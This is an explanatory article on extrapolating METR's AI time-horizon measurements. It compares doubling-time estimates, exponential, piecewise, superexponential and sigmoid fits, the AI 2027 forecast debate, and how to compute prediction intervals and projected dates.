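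In a made-up example, this effect halves the doubling time. Two models are released 286 days apart, and contractors' times put their horizons at 16 and 64 minutes. That is two doublings, or one every 143 days. If the estimates put the 16-minute tasks at 4 minutes and leave the 64-minute tasks unchanged, the same results give four doublings, or one every 71.5 days.

Over a year, doubling every 70 days instead of every 143 adds about 2.7 doublings. For errors in the time estimates to explain all of that difference, the estimates for the easiest tasks would have to be about six times too short relative to those for the harder ones. Errors of that size are plausible. When METR timed people on a small set of changes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. But those figures show the overall effect of familiarity, not how it differs between easy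 and hard tasks, so they don't prove that familiarity accounts for the whole gap. Kwa and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility.

### METR's published doubling times

The table brings together the main estimates from METR's tasks. The years are those in which the models came out.

| Source | Tasks | Years | Frontier models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
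| Kwa and colleagues | Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 12 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 166–240 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | Original | 2024 | | 143 days (4.7 months) | |
| Greenblatt | Original | 2025, to August | | about 135 days (4.4 months) | |
| METR, January 2026 | Original | 2019–2025 | 17 | 195.8 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Original | 2023–2025 | | 165.3 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days |
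| METR, January 2026 | Original | 2024–2025 | | 108.9 days (3.6 months) | |
| METR, January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019–2025 | 11, plus 3 from the original suite | 196.5 days (6.5 months) | |
| METR, January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023–2025 | 11 | 130.8 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024–2025 | | 88.6 days (2.9 months) | |
| Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 suite | | | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | |

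The doubling times often quoted from METR, of seven, four and 3.6 months, aren't repeated measurements of the same thing. The first two cover different periods, and the third, from November, comes from a new set of tasks. METR's original suite had already given 3.6 months for models since 2024, and Time Horizon 1.1 had given 2.9. The November figure also lies inside the interval that METR published in January for models since 2023. It supports the view that growth has stayed much faster than the old seven-month rate, but it is weak evidence of a further acceleration during 2026.

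### The tasks of November 2026

Even the enlarged January suite was nearly saturated by the end of February, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and open-ended tasks that need the kind of judgement AI research requires. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

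Progress on the open-ended tasks is harder to fit with a trend line. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is an improvement, but a doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. The 27-hour result therefore applies only to checkable tasks.

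The 27-hour result also can't simply be added to the end of the old chart, because a usable slope requires older and newer models to be measured on the same tasks. The rise from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which by Cotra's account came out only two and a half months later, implies a doubling time of two months. The rise from those 12 hours to the 27 that METR reported nine and a half months after Opus 4.6's release implies a doubling time of up to eight months. The doubling times differ because the 12-hour figure was very uncertain and the 27 hours came from harder tasks, not because progress slowed that sharply within a year.

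### What a high R² leaves out

Analysts often support a trend line by quoting its R², the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the line's value on model i's release date. An R² of 1 means every point is on the line. On METR's chart the denominator is large because time horizons rose by almost 12 doublings between GPT-2 and o3, so a miss of a doubling or so at the end is small by comparison. The line through the three models in the first example has an R² of 0.99, even though the horizon doubled about one and a half times as fast in the second part of the period as in the first.

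Suppose instead that a new model comes out every six months for six years, and that for the first five years the horizon doubles exactly every seven months. The table shows the results of fitting a single line to all 13 models for each of three versions of the sixth year.

| What happens in the sixth year | R² | Doubling time of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months continues | 1.000 | 7.0 months |
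| Horizon doubles every 3.5 months | 0.988 | 6.4 months |
| No growth at all | 0.982 | 7.7 months |

A reader cannot tell from an R² of 0.98 alone whether progress has just doubled in speed or stopped. METR's January revision is a milder example from real data. Over the whole period, R² fell slightly and the doubling time changed by less than a day, but the doubling time since 2023 became 21% shorter.

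When a line is fitted to the last year alone, a single model can change the doubling time substantially. The seven record-setting models of 2025 have a doubling time of 147 days on the original suite, with an R² of 0.88. Without Claude Opus 4.5, the last of the seven, it is 179 days. With the other six unchanged, the doubling time is 247 days if Claude Opus 4.5 is placed at the low end of METR's 95% interval (110 minutes) and 91 days if it is placed at the high end (1,268 minutes).

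The least-squares formula shows why. If one model's horizon is wrong by d doublings, the slope changes by

d × (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The denominator grows with the square of the time span and with the number of models, so a single model affects the slope less when the line covers more models and a longer period. Doubling Opus 4.5's horizon would shorten the 2025 doubling time from 147 days to 114. Doubling the horizon of the last of 13 models spread evenly over six years would shorten a 207-day doubling time only to 200.

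## Choosing between a straight line, a bend and a curve

Quoting a single doubling time assumes that the trend is a straight line on a log scale, but METR's data are also consistent with other shapes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in early 2026, fits four shapes to METR's January data, which include models up to GPT-5.2. Models' ability rises with release date along a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law or an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. The ability scale is tied to the logarithm of the time humans need for a task, so the straight line means ordinary exponential growth in time horizons. The quadratic curve means superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

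All four shapes fit the models' passes and failures about equally well. Each has a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual result, of 0.067. The table shows when each shape reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
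| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The post seems to count a month as about 730 hours rather than METR's 167 working hours. With 167 hours, its straight line, which doubles every 4.3 months, would have been below one hour at the end of 2025. The straight line and the quadratic curve reach the nearer level ten months apart and the further level more than two and a half years apart.

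Thomas Kwa of METR commented on the post, objecting that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes probably wouldn't fit the early models. The post's author then refitted all four shapes to the full record. They still scored about the same, but with the older models included, the trajectory had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

### One exponential

The formula log₂ h = a + t/T has two adjustable numbers, the starting height a and the doubling time T. Kwa and colleagues chose it because it fitted far better than a hyperbola or a straight line on an ordinary axis, and because they had only 12 frontier models. A shape with three or four adjustable numbers can fit the chance variation in 12 points, which then distorts the forecast.

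A single exponential cannot represent a change in growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay further above their long-run line than chance would explain (p = 0.006), and took this as a sign that growth might have sped up in 2024 and early 2025. When growth speeds up, a line fitted to all the points tilts up only a little, so it is too low at its right-hand end, where projections start. In the earlier example of 13 models over six years, with a doubling time that falls from 7 months to 3.5 in the last year, the fitted line ends a full doubling below the newest model. Its projections therefore start from half that model's measured time horizon.

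### Two exponentials with a break in 2024

A break lets the slope change once:

log₂ h = a + bt + c × max(0, t − s)

The last term is zero until the break date s. The doubling time is 1/b before the break and 1/(b + c) after it. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 70.

Most people who have looked for a bend have put it in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. In the LessWrong post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, software automatically placed the bend in March 2024 for 50% time horizons and in April for 80%. A commenter on another post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, thought it could be as late as the middle of the year. These dates span seven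 months, which is unsurprising because only a handful of frontier models came out in that time.

Epoch AI made a more thorough comparison in April 2026, testing eight shapes on four measures of capability. On three of the measures (its own index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best shape was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

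Splitting by type of model avoids the search for a break date, s. But Epoch AI reports that on any one measure, several accelerating curves did about as well as the split. The evidence for faster growth since 2024 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a sudden break.

The agreement between measures may also be weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that benchmarks depend heavily on the models that exist at the time. The acceleration in both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons could therefore come from a shared measurement artefact. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's scale can explain only part of the acceleration.

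A line with a break also raises the question of when the next break will come. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. This trend has three straight segments, and there is no data yet for the third.

### A curve that reaches infinity

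The best-known superexponential curve comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its supporting forecast estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. In one of the forecast's two methods, the forecasters extend METR's 80% time horizon to the level they think a superhuman coder would need. They gave 45% weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

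The write-up described this curve in words. The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, turned the description into a formula. Let the first doubling take T₀ and let each later one be shorter by a fraction α. The first n doublings then take

t = T₀ × (1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹) = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α

Rearranging gives (1 − α)ⁿ = 1 − αt/T₀, and taking logarithms gives the number of doublings by time t:

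n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

After n doublings the time horizon is H₀ × 2ⁿ, so

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. As t approaches T₀/α, the bracket shrinks to zero and H goes to infinity. *AI 2027* used a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, so H reaches infinity at 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The table compares this curve with an exponential that has the same starting horizon and a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

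| Months after the start | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | about 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The two differ by about 20% after a year, far less than the error bar on any of METR's points, and by a factor of about 150 after three years.

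titotal's main objection is that the starting level H₀ does not appear in T₀/α. The curve could start at a nanosecond, and it would still pass any threshold before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tried this on the forecast's own code, replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder still came out in 2026. The formula shows what goes wrong. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes almost 36 doublings, which use up 44 of the 45 months. By then a doubling takes only three days, and everything from 15 minutes to infinity happens in the last month.

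AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the arithmetic but rejects this use of the curve. It ties the doubling time to the time horizon the models have reached, not to the calendar date, so a lower starting horizon should make the first doubling take longer and move the whole curve to the right. Suppose the true horizon at the start was 7.5 minutes, half the assumed value. Reaching 15 minutes then takes one extra doubling of 4.5/0.9 = 5 months, and the curve reaches infinity after 50 months instead of 45.

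The reply makes the curve consistent, but the date it reaches infinity still depends on the length of the first doubling and on α, which are both hard to measure. The forecasters' 80% range for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months. With α at 10%, the curve would therefore reach infinity in 25 to 90 months. The original forecast also fixed α at exactly 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, an α of 5% would double the time to infinity to 90 months, and an α of 15% would cut it to 30.

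### Would a general AI have an infinite time horizon?

The case for a curve that grows faster than an exponential rests less on METR's data than on an argument Kwa and colleagues make in an appendix. Suppose an AI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%. Its 80% time horizon is then infinite, because it succeeds at least 80% of the time however long a task takes people. An exponential is finite on every date, so if such an AI ever arrives, time horizons must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

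titotal doubts that time horizons should shoot to infinity. METR measures how often a model succeeds, not whether it does better than a person, and success so far falls as tasks get longer. If it goes on falling, even a very capable AI will drop below 80% somewhere. The AI Futures Project considers this possible but unlikely. Its authors argue that an AI with better planning and error correction than people would keep its success rate above 80% at every length, particularly if it gets more time and computing power for longer tasks.

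Even if they are right, the argument doesn't establish when the bend begins. They concede that time horizons could double at a steady pace for years and shoot up only just before a fully general AI appears, but they expect the acceleration to show earlier. Long projects depend on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, they argue, and a model that improves at these skills improves at many kinds of long task at once. Going from a one-month horizon to two months might then take less progress than going from one minute to two. titotal finds the opposite at least as plausible, because AI models learn from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

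Neither side has measurements of tasks that long. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, instead estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, before working out what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of going from one to four hours with going from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. By these estimates, a constant 10% reduction per doubling is too large for short tasks and too small for long ones. The group kept the formula for its next model, with a central value of 8%, because it found no better formula that was equally simple.

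In the AI Futures model, this number is called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which is 1 − α. According to METR's note on limitations, changing it can move the model's date for the first automated coder, an AI that could take over a company's programming, from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on what its value should be. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found a similar lack of evidence using a different method. One of the curves it fitted becomes infinite on an unknown date, and the range of likely dates after the fit was practically the same as the range assumed before it.

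An accelerating curve doesn't have to reach infinity. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they were nearly identical over the measured period. One, the *AI 2027* formula with α at 8.4%, becomes infinite by 2030, while the other gives a time horizon of a few months for that year. The AI Futures Project liked this demonstration and wrote that it could have appeared on its own blog.

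The exchange also revealed ordinary mistakes. titotal ran the model backwards and found that its superexponential version matched METR's earlier data points badly. Lifland and his co-authors traced much of this to a bug in the code that speeds up research as AI improves. Fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections prompted by outside criticism, plus a few of their own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. With the bug fixed, the superexponential version matched the past much better, which they attributed to luck because they had not run this check before publishing.

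### A sigmoid

A sigmoid rises like an exponential at first and then levels off:

h(t) = γ × σ(δ(t − m))

Here γ is the ceiling, δ sets the steepness, and m is the date of the inflection point, when the time horizon is half the ceiling. After that date, each month adds fewer minutes to the time horizon than the month before.

The case for a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, is that single technologies tend to improve quickly when they are new and then run into limits. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (preprint, 9 February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fair, because they chose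 their curve to minimise errors in the time horizons, while METR's line minimises errors in their logarithms.

Whether a curve is fitted to raw minutes or on a log scale determines which models influence it most. Suppose a curve misses a model at 160 minutes by 10%, and misses GPT-2 by a factor of ten, giving it 20 seconds instead of 2. In minutes, the errors are 16 and 0.3, so after squaring, the 10% error counts about 2,800 times as much. On a log scale, the errors are 0.14 and 3.3 doublings, so after squaring, the tenfold error counts nearly 600 times as much. A fit to raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the models of 2025.

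A reconstruction of the published curve, using a sigmoid with an inflection point on 6 June 2025 that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes and GPT-5's 137 minutes, has a ceiling of about three and a half hours. It won't match the published curve exactly, but it must be similar, because the published curve typically misses the points by only about five minutes. The table compares the reconstruction with three other models on METR's original tasks.

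| Model | Measured | Sigmoid | Error in minutes | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 5 millionths of a second | 0.03 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 6 seconds | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 81 minutes | 13 | 0.2 |

The curve fits GPT-2 best of the three models and o3 worst when the error is measured in minutes, but in doublings it doesn't match the first four years of the chart at all. On a log scale, a sigmoid starts out straight and then only flattens, so no choice of γ, δ and m will reproduce the faster growth since 2024.

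Fitting raw minutes would suit someone who cares about the next few hours of time horizon and doesn't mind how well the curve describes 2019. But it can't show that growth since 2019 was not exponential, because the models from before 2024 hardly affect the fit.

### What later models did to the ceiling

METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is above the reconstructed ceiling, but the interval extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes, so this measurement alone would not rule the ceiling out. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon it corrected in March to about 12 hours. The website Globaia gives roughly 17 hours for April, a figure METR flags as less reliable. In November METR reported up to 27 hours.

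The later figures come from revised task suites, so they are not strictly comparable with the data behind the sigmoid. The January revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to about five and a half hours, and 27 hours is almost five times that. The ceiling was too low, and models passed it within weeks.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which multiplies one sigmoid for AI models' basic abilities by another for reasoning. It put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential until about July. An exponential that starts from o3's 110 minutes and doubles every six and a half months reaches less than 9 hours by July 2026. The forecast was already too low, because Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, stands at 12 hours even after the correction.

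The paper did not offer a forecast, so none of this makes it a failed one. Its stated goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and it called continued exponential improvement plausible. It had a point about fragility, since a different choice of scale turned the same data into a plateau. The later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, keeps this modest aim in its abstract, but its subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes a much stronger claim that the measurements of 2026 don't support.

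### Why METR does not fit a sigmoid

Ge and colleagues say METR found an inflection point far in the future. But METR says in the current version of its paper that without any sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether a plateau will come. METR adds on its chart page that small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available.

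A sigmoid falls below the exponential it started from by the fraction h/γ. When models have reached 10% of the ceiling, they are 10% below the exponential, or 0.15 doublings. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, they are exactly one doubling below. METR's error bars have usually spanned about a doubling in each direction, so a plateau could go undetected in a single model's result until models reached that point. If the ceiling were 100 hours, a model at 27 hours would be less than half a doubling below the exponential.

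*AI 2027* had the same problem with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. It forecast when AI would reach a score of 1.5, its estimate for the best human. It assumed a ceiling of 2.0, fitted the rest of the curve, and reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. As titotal pointed out, all of those ceilings are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that AI scores were already close to their maximum, which titotal didn't believe either.

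So the lack of a visible plateau is weak evidence that none is coming, but it is a good reason not to predict when one will start.

### Tests for comparing shapes

A shape with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, so a fair comparison has to charge for them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common way to do this:

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

S is the sum of squared errors, k the number of adjustable numbers and n the number of AI models. The preferred shape is the one with the lowest BIC. With 12 AI models, an extra adjustable number has to reduce S by at least 19% to lower the BIC. A break adds two adjustable numbers, the date and the new slope, so it has to reduce S by at least 34%. Epoch AI used this criterion to decide whether to include a break.

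Even this penalty is too small for someone who tries every possible break date and keeps the best, because one of them may fit well by luck. A simple check is to generate a thousand sets of points from a single straight line with realistic scatter, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds an equally large improvement. Kwa and colleagues recommended a formal test for a break if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued, which it has.

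Holding out the latest models is a more direct test, since the line is meant to predict new models. Epoch AI fitted each of its eight shapes to the early models only, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process. Its main score was the average prediction error over the next six months. Testing on later models protects against overfitting but not against hindsight, because whoever chose the eight shapes already knew that reasoning models had arrived.

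The table applies the same idea to two lines from the earlier three-model example, both starting from o3 in April 2025. The slower one doubles every 191 days, the average since GPT-2, and the faster one every 149 days, the average since GPT-4.

| Held-out model | Slower line | Faster line | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.5 hours | 5.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
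| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 hours | 8.0 hours | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The faster line is closer for both models, but all four predictions lie inside the intervals. Two models less than a year ahead aren't enough to tell a doubling time of five months from one of six.

Errors should be measured in doublings for every candidate, whichever scale the analyst used for fitting. Otherwise the two or three newest models decide the result, as they did for the sigmoid. It also helps to remove each model in turn and see whether the best-fitting shape changes. The newest models matter most for a bend, and their time horizons are the least settled. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the March correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. This slightly flattened the end of the chart, although the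 models themselves had not changed.

When several shapes pass these tests, the chart should show them all, and forecasters should state how much weight they give each one. *AI 2027*, for example, put 45% on superexponential growth and 10% on growth slower than exponential. The choice of shape matters more the further the trend is extended. For a one-month time horizon, the straight line, the power law and the quadratic curve give dates at most ten months apart, with overlapping ranges, so a single range can cover all three. For a 125-year time horizon, the date depends mostly on which shape the analyst picked.

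## Extending the line to a date and stating the uncertainty

To turn a trend line into a date, an analyst needs a current level, a target level and a doubling time. If the doubling time T stays constant, the wait until the line crosses the target is

wait = T × log₂(target/current)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, and each doubling takes T. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The table extends the trend from 27 hours to a working week, a working month and a working year, using both the 3.6-month doubling time and METR's older long-run figure of about seven months.

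| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.57 | 2.0 months (January 2027) | 4.0 months (March 2027) |
| 167 hours | 2.63 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18.4 months (June 2028) |
| 2,000 hours | 6.21 | 22.4 months (October 2028) | 43.5 months (July 2030) |

These dates are counted from 20 November 2026, when METR published the result. METR's chart plots models by release date, so a stricter count would start from the 27-hour model's release date. If the model came out six weeks before METR published the result, every date in the table would be six weeks earlier.

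### Choosing the target

Kwa and colleagues chose the month of 167 hours as a level at which AI could produce large economic value or cause a catastrophe. They gave two reasons. The first was a 2023 argument by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that an AI able to outperform most experts who have a month for a task would also be better than people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. The second was that a new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with a one-month time horizon might be able to learn how a company works as a person does.

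Neither reason is specific to 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues point out that Ngo was writing about all kinds of intellectual work, while METR's projection covers only software and research tasks. According to their source on new employees, settling in can take from a few weeks to more than a year. A target twice as high would be about as easy to defend, and it would make the projected date one doubling time later.

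The definition of a month makes a larger difference. METR counts working hours because people can't work around the clock. A calendar month has about 730 hours, which is 2.1 doublings more than METR's month. An analyst who used 730 hours would get a date 7.7 months later at the faster rate and 15 months later at the slower one, although both definitions would give a date for "one-month tasks".

The required success rate matters just as much. All the dates in the table are for a 50% chance of success. If 80% time horizons are still 2 to 2.6 doublings shorter than 50% horizons, as in METR's original data, models will reach a given task length at 80% success seven to nine months later, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months.

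It isn't clear what a target of one working year means. Cotra notes that very few jobs take a year in the way that fixing one failing test takes an hour. Most large software projects can be divided into pieces that last a few weeks, so an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough could itself take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need.

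METR's note on limitations raises a related problem. All the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months involves other people. A three-year time horizon could mean that an AI can take a person's place on a three-year project with the same feedback from a manager, or that it can do the job completely independently. The note concludes that there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involves back-and-forth with a person. The October 2028 date for 2,000 hours is therefore calculated correctly, but what an AI could do at that point is poorly defined. A projection to 40 or 167 hours is much easier to interpret.

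### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

A twofold error in the starting level moves the date by one doubling time, however far away the target is. If the best models were really at 13.5 hours in November 2026, every date in the faster column would be 3.6 months later and every date in the slower column seven months later.

An error in the doubling time adds up with each doubling. The doubling times in the two columns differ by 3.4 months, so their dates are two months apart for the working week, nine for the working month and 21 for the working year.

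Kwa and colleagues argued that the slope affects the forecast date much more than the level does. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a month of work. At 218 days per doubling, the line would reach a month 4.8 years after o1's release. A doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years to that, while a starting time horizon half as long would add only 0.6.

The argument is weaker when only 2.6 doublings remain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. The error would change doubling times by less than 10%, which amounts to at most 0.26 of a doubling over this distance. It would therefore affect the date of one-month tasks more than four times as much by moving the trend line's level as by changing its slope. The slope still matters, but mainly because different periods and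 task suites give very different doubling times.

Combining the two errors gives a rough outer range. If the true level was 54 hours and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the line crosses 167 hours after six months. If the true level was 13.5 hours and the doubling time is seven months, the line crosses after 25 months. The crossing date could be anywhere from May 2027 to the start of 2029. This range does not correspond to any particular probability.

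### Where to start the line

An analyst can start the extended line at the newest point or at the height of the fitted line on the same date. For METR's original data, the two choices give dates about half a year apart. If time horizons start from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and double every 207 days, they reach 167 hours in late December 2028. METR's central date is later, in mid-2029, because o3 lies above the fitted line.

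The better choice depends on why the newest point is off the line. If one model scored higher because the tasks happened to suit it, the next model will probably fall back towards the line. If the model is better because its developer found a better training method, later models will probably keep the gain, and a projection from the fitted line will be too low from the start.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found that forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies were more accurate on average when they started from the latest value than when they came from a fitted line, especially over short periods. A manufacturer that has learnt to make something more cheaply doesn't usually forget how. AI developers also keep methods that work, but METR's points have much larger measurement errors than most prices.

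A projection that starts from the newest point carries all of that point's error. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a line from the central estimate takes 16 months from the model's release to reach 167 hours. Lines from the lower and upper ends of the interval take 21 and 6 months.

The newest record is also more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, because when several models of similar ability come out, the one with the luckiest measurement tends to become the record. An analyst who thinks that half of the record's height above the trend line is measurement error can start the projection halfway between the line and the record on the log scale.

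### The prediction interval of a fitted line

The usual formula for the uncertainty of an extended regression line is the prediction interval. If a line passes through n models, the 95% range for the log time horizon of a new model at date x₀ is

ŷ₀ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here ŷ₀ is the height of the line at x₀, s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are few points. The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's scatter around the line. The 1/n comes from uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term from uncertainty about its slope. Leaving out the 1 gives the confidence interval for the line, which is narrower.

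Suppose six models come out at equal intervals over 12 months. They scatter around the fitted line by 0.5 doublings, and the line has a doubling time of four months, or 0.25 doublings a month. The models' dates are 0, 2.4, 4.8, 7.2, 9.6 and 12 months, so x̄ is 6 and the sum of squared distances from it is 100.8. The standard error of the slope is

0.5 / √100.8 = 0.05 doublings a month

With six points and two fitted numbers, t is 2.78, so the 95% interval for the slope is 0.25 ± 0.14, or 0.11 to 0.39 doublings a month. Dividing 1 by each end gives a doubling time of 2.6 to 9 months. A year of data from six well-behaved models is therefore not enough to distinguish METR's newest rate from its old one.

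The next table extends the line. Each uncertainty is a factor by which the true value could be higher or lower.

| Months after the last model | Growth along the line | Uncertainty of the line | Uncertainty of a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 times | 3.4 times | 4.7 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 5.9 times | 7.5 times |
| 24 | 64 times | 18 times | 21 times |

If the line is at 10 hours on the date of the last model, it reaches 640 hours two years later. The 95% range for a new model on that date is 30 to about 13,600 hours, or less than a working week to almost seven working years. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the slope, because the last term in the formula grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data.

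The uncertainty of a date is lopsided. A target 16 times higher than the end of the line is four doublings away, and the line reaches it after 16 months. The edges of the line's 95% confidence interval reach it after 8 months and after 43. A single plus-or-minus figure would hide how much longer than 16 months the wait could be. If the scatter were a whole doubling instead of half of one, the interval for the slope would include zero, and the date would have no upper limit.

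Even these ranges are too narrow for a real chart, because the formula assumes that the trend stays straight and that each model's error is independent. Errors shared across the models METR tested, such as from an unusually easy set of tasks or wrong task lengths, can move the whole line without changing the scatter around it, so the prediction interval doesn't account for them. Models also share methods with their predecessors, especially within one company, so six models may provide less information than six independent observations.

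The formula also assumes that METR measures every model equally well, but the newest models, which strongly affect the slope, have the widest error bars. It does not account for the analyst's choice of period, such as a decision to start the line just before a steep stretch.

### METR's projection for one-month tasks

METR first published its projection for one-month tasks in March 2025. The current version of the paper, which includes o3, puts the central date in mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide.

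Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by simulation rather than with the prediction-interval formula. They changed the data at random 10,000 times, fitted a new line each time, and recorded when it crossed 167 hours. They did this separately for several sources of error. To see how much the date depended on the particular tasks, runs and models in the sample, they drew new samples of each. To represent uncertain human times, they multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on how much people's times had varied. They also varied the settings of the curve fit and the weight given to similar tasks.

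Resampling tasks improves on the simple formula because the resulting range of dates reflects errors that the models share. When a resampled suite happens to contain easier tasks, all the models' time horizons rise together. The test of human times is less demanding. METR's note on limitations reports that random errors in task lengths had very little effect, but independent errors in 170 tasks mostly cancel out. The test doesn't include an error shared by all the longest tasks, which would not cancel out.

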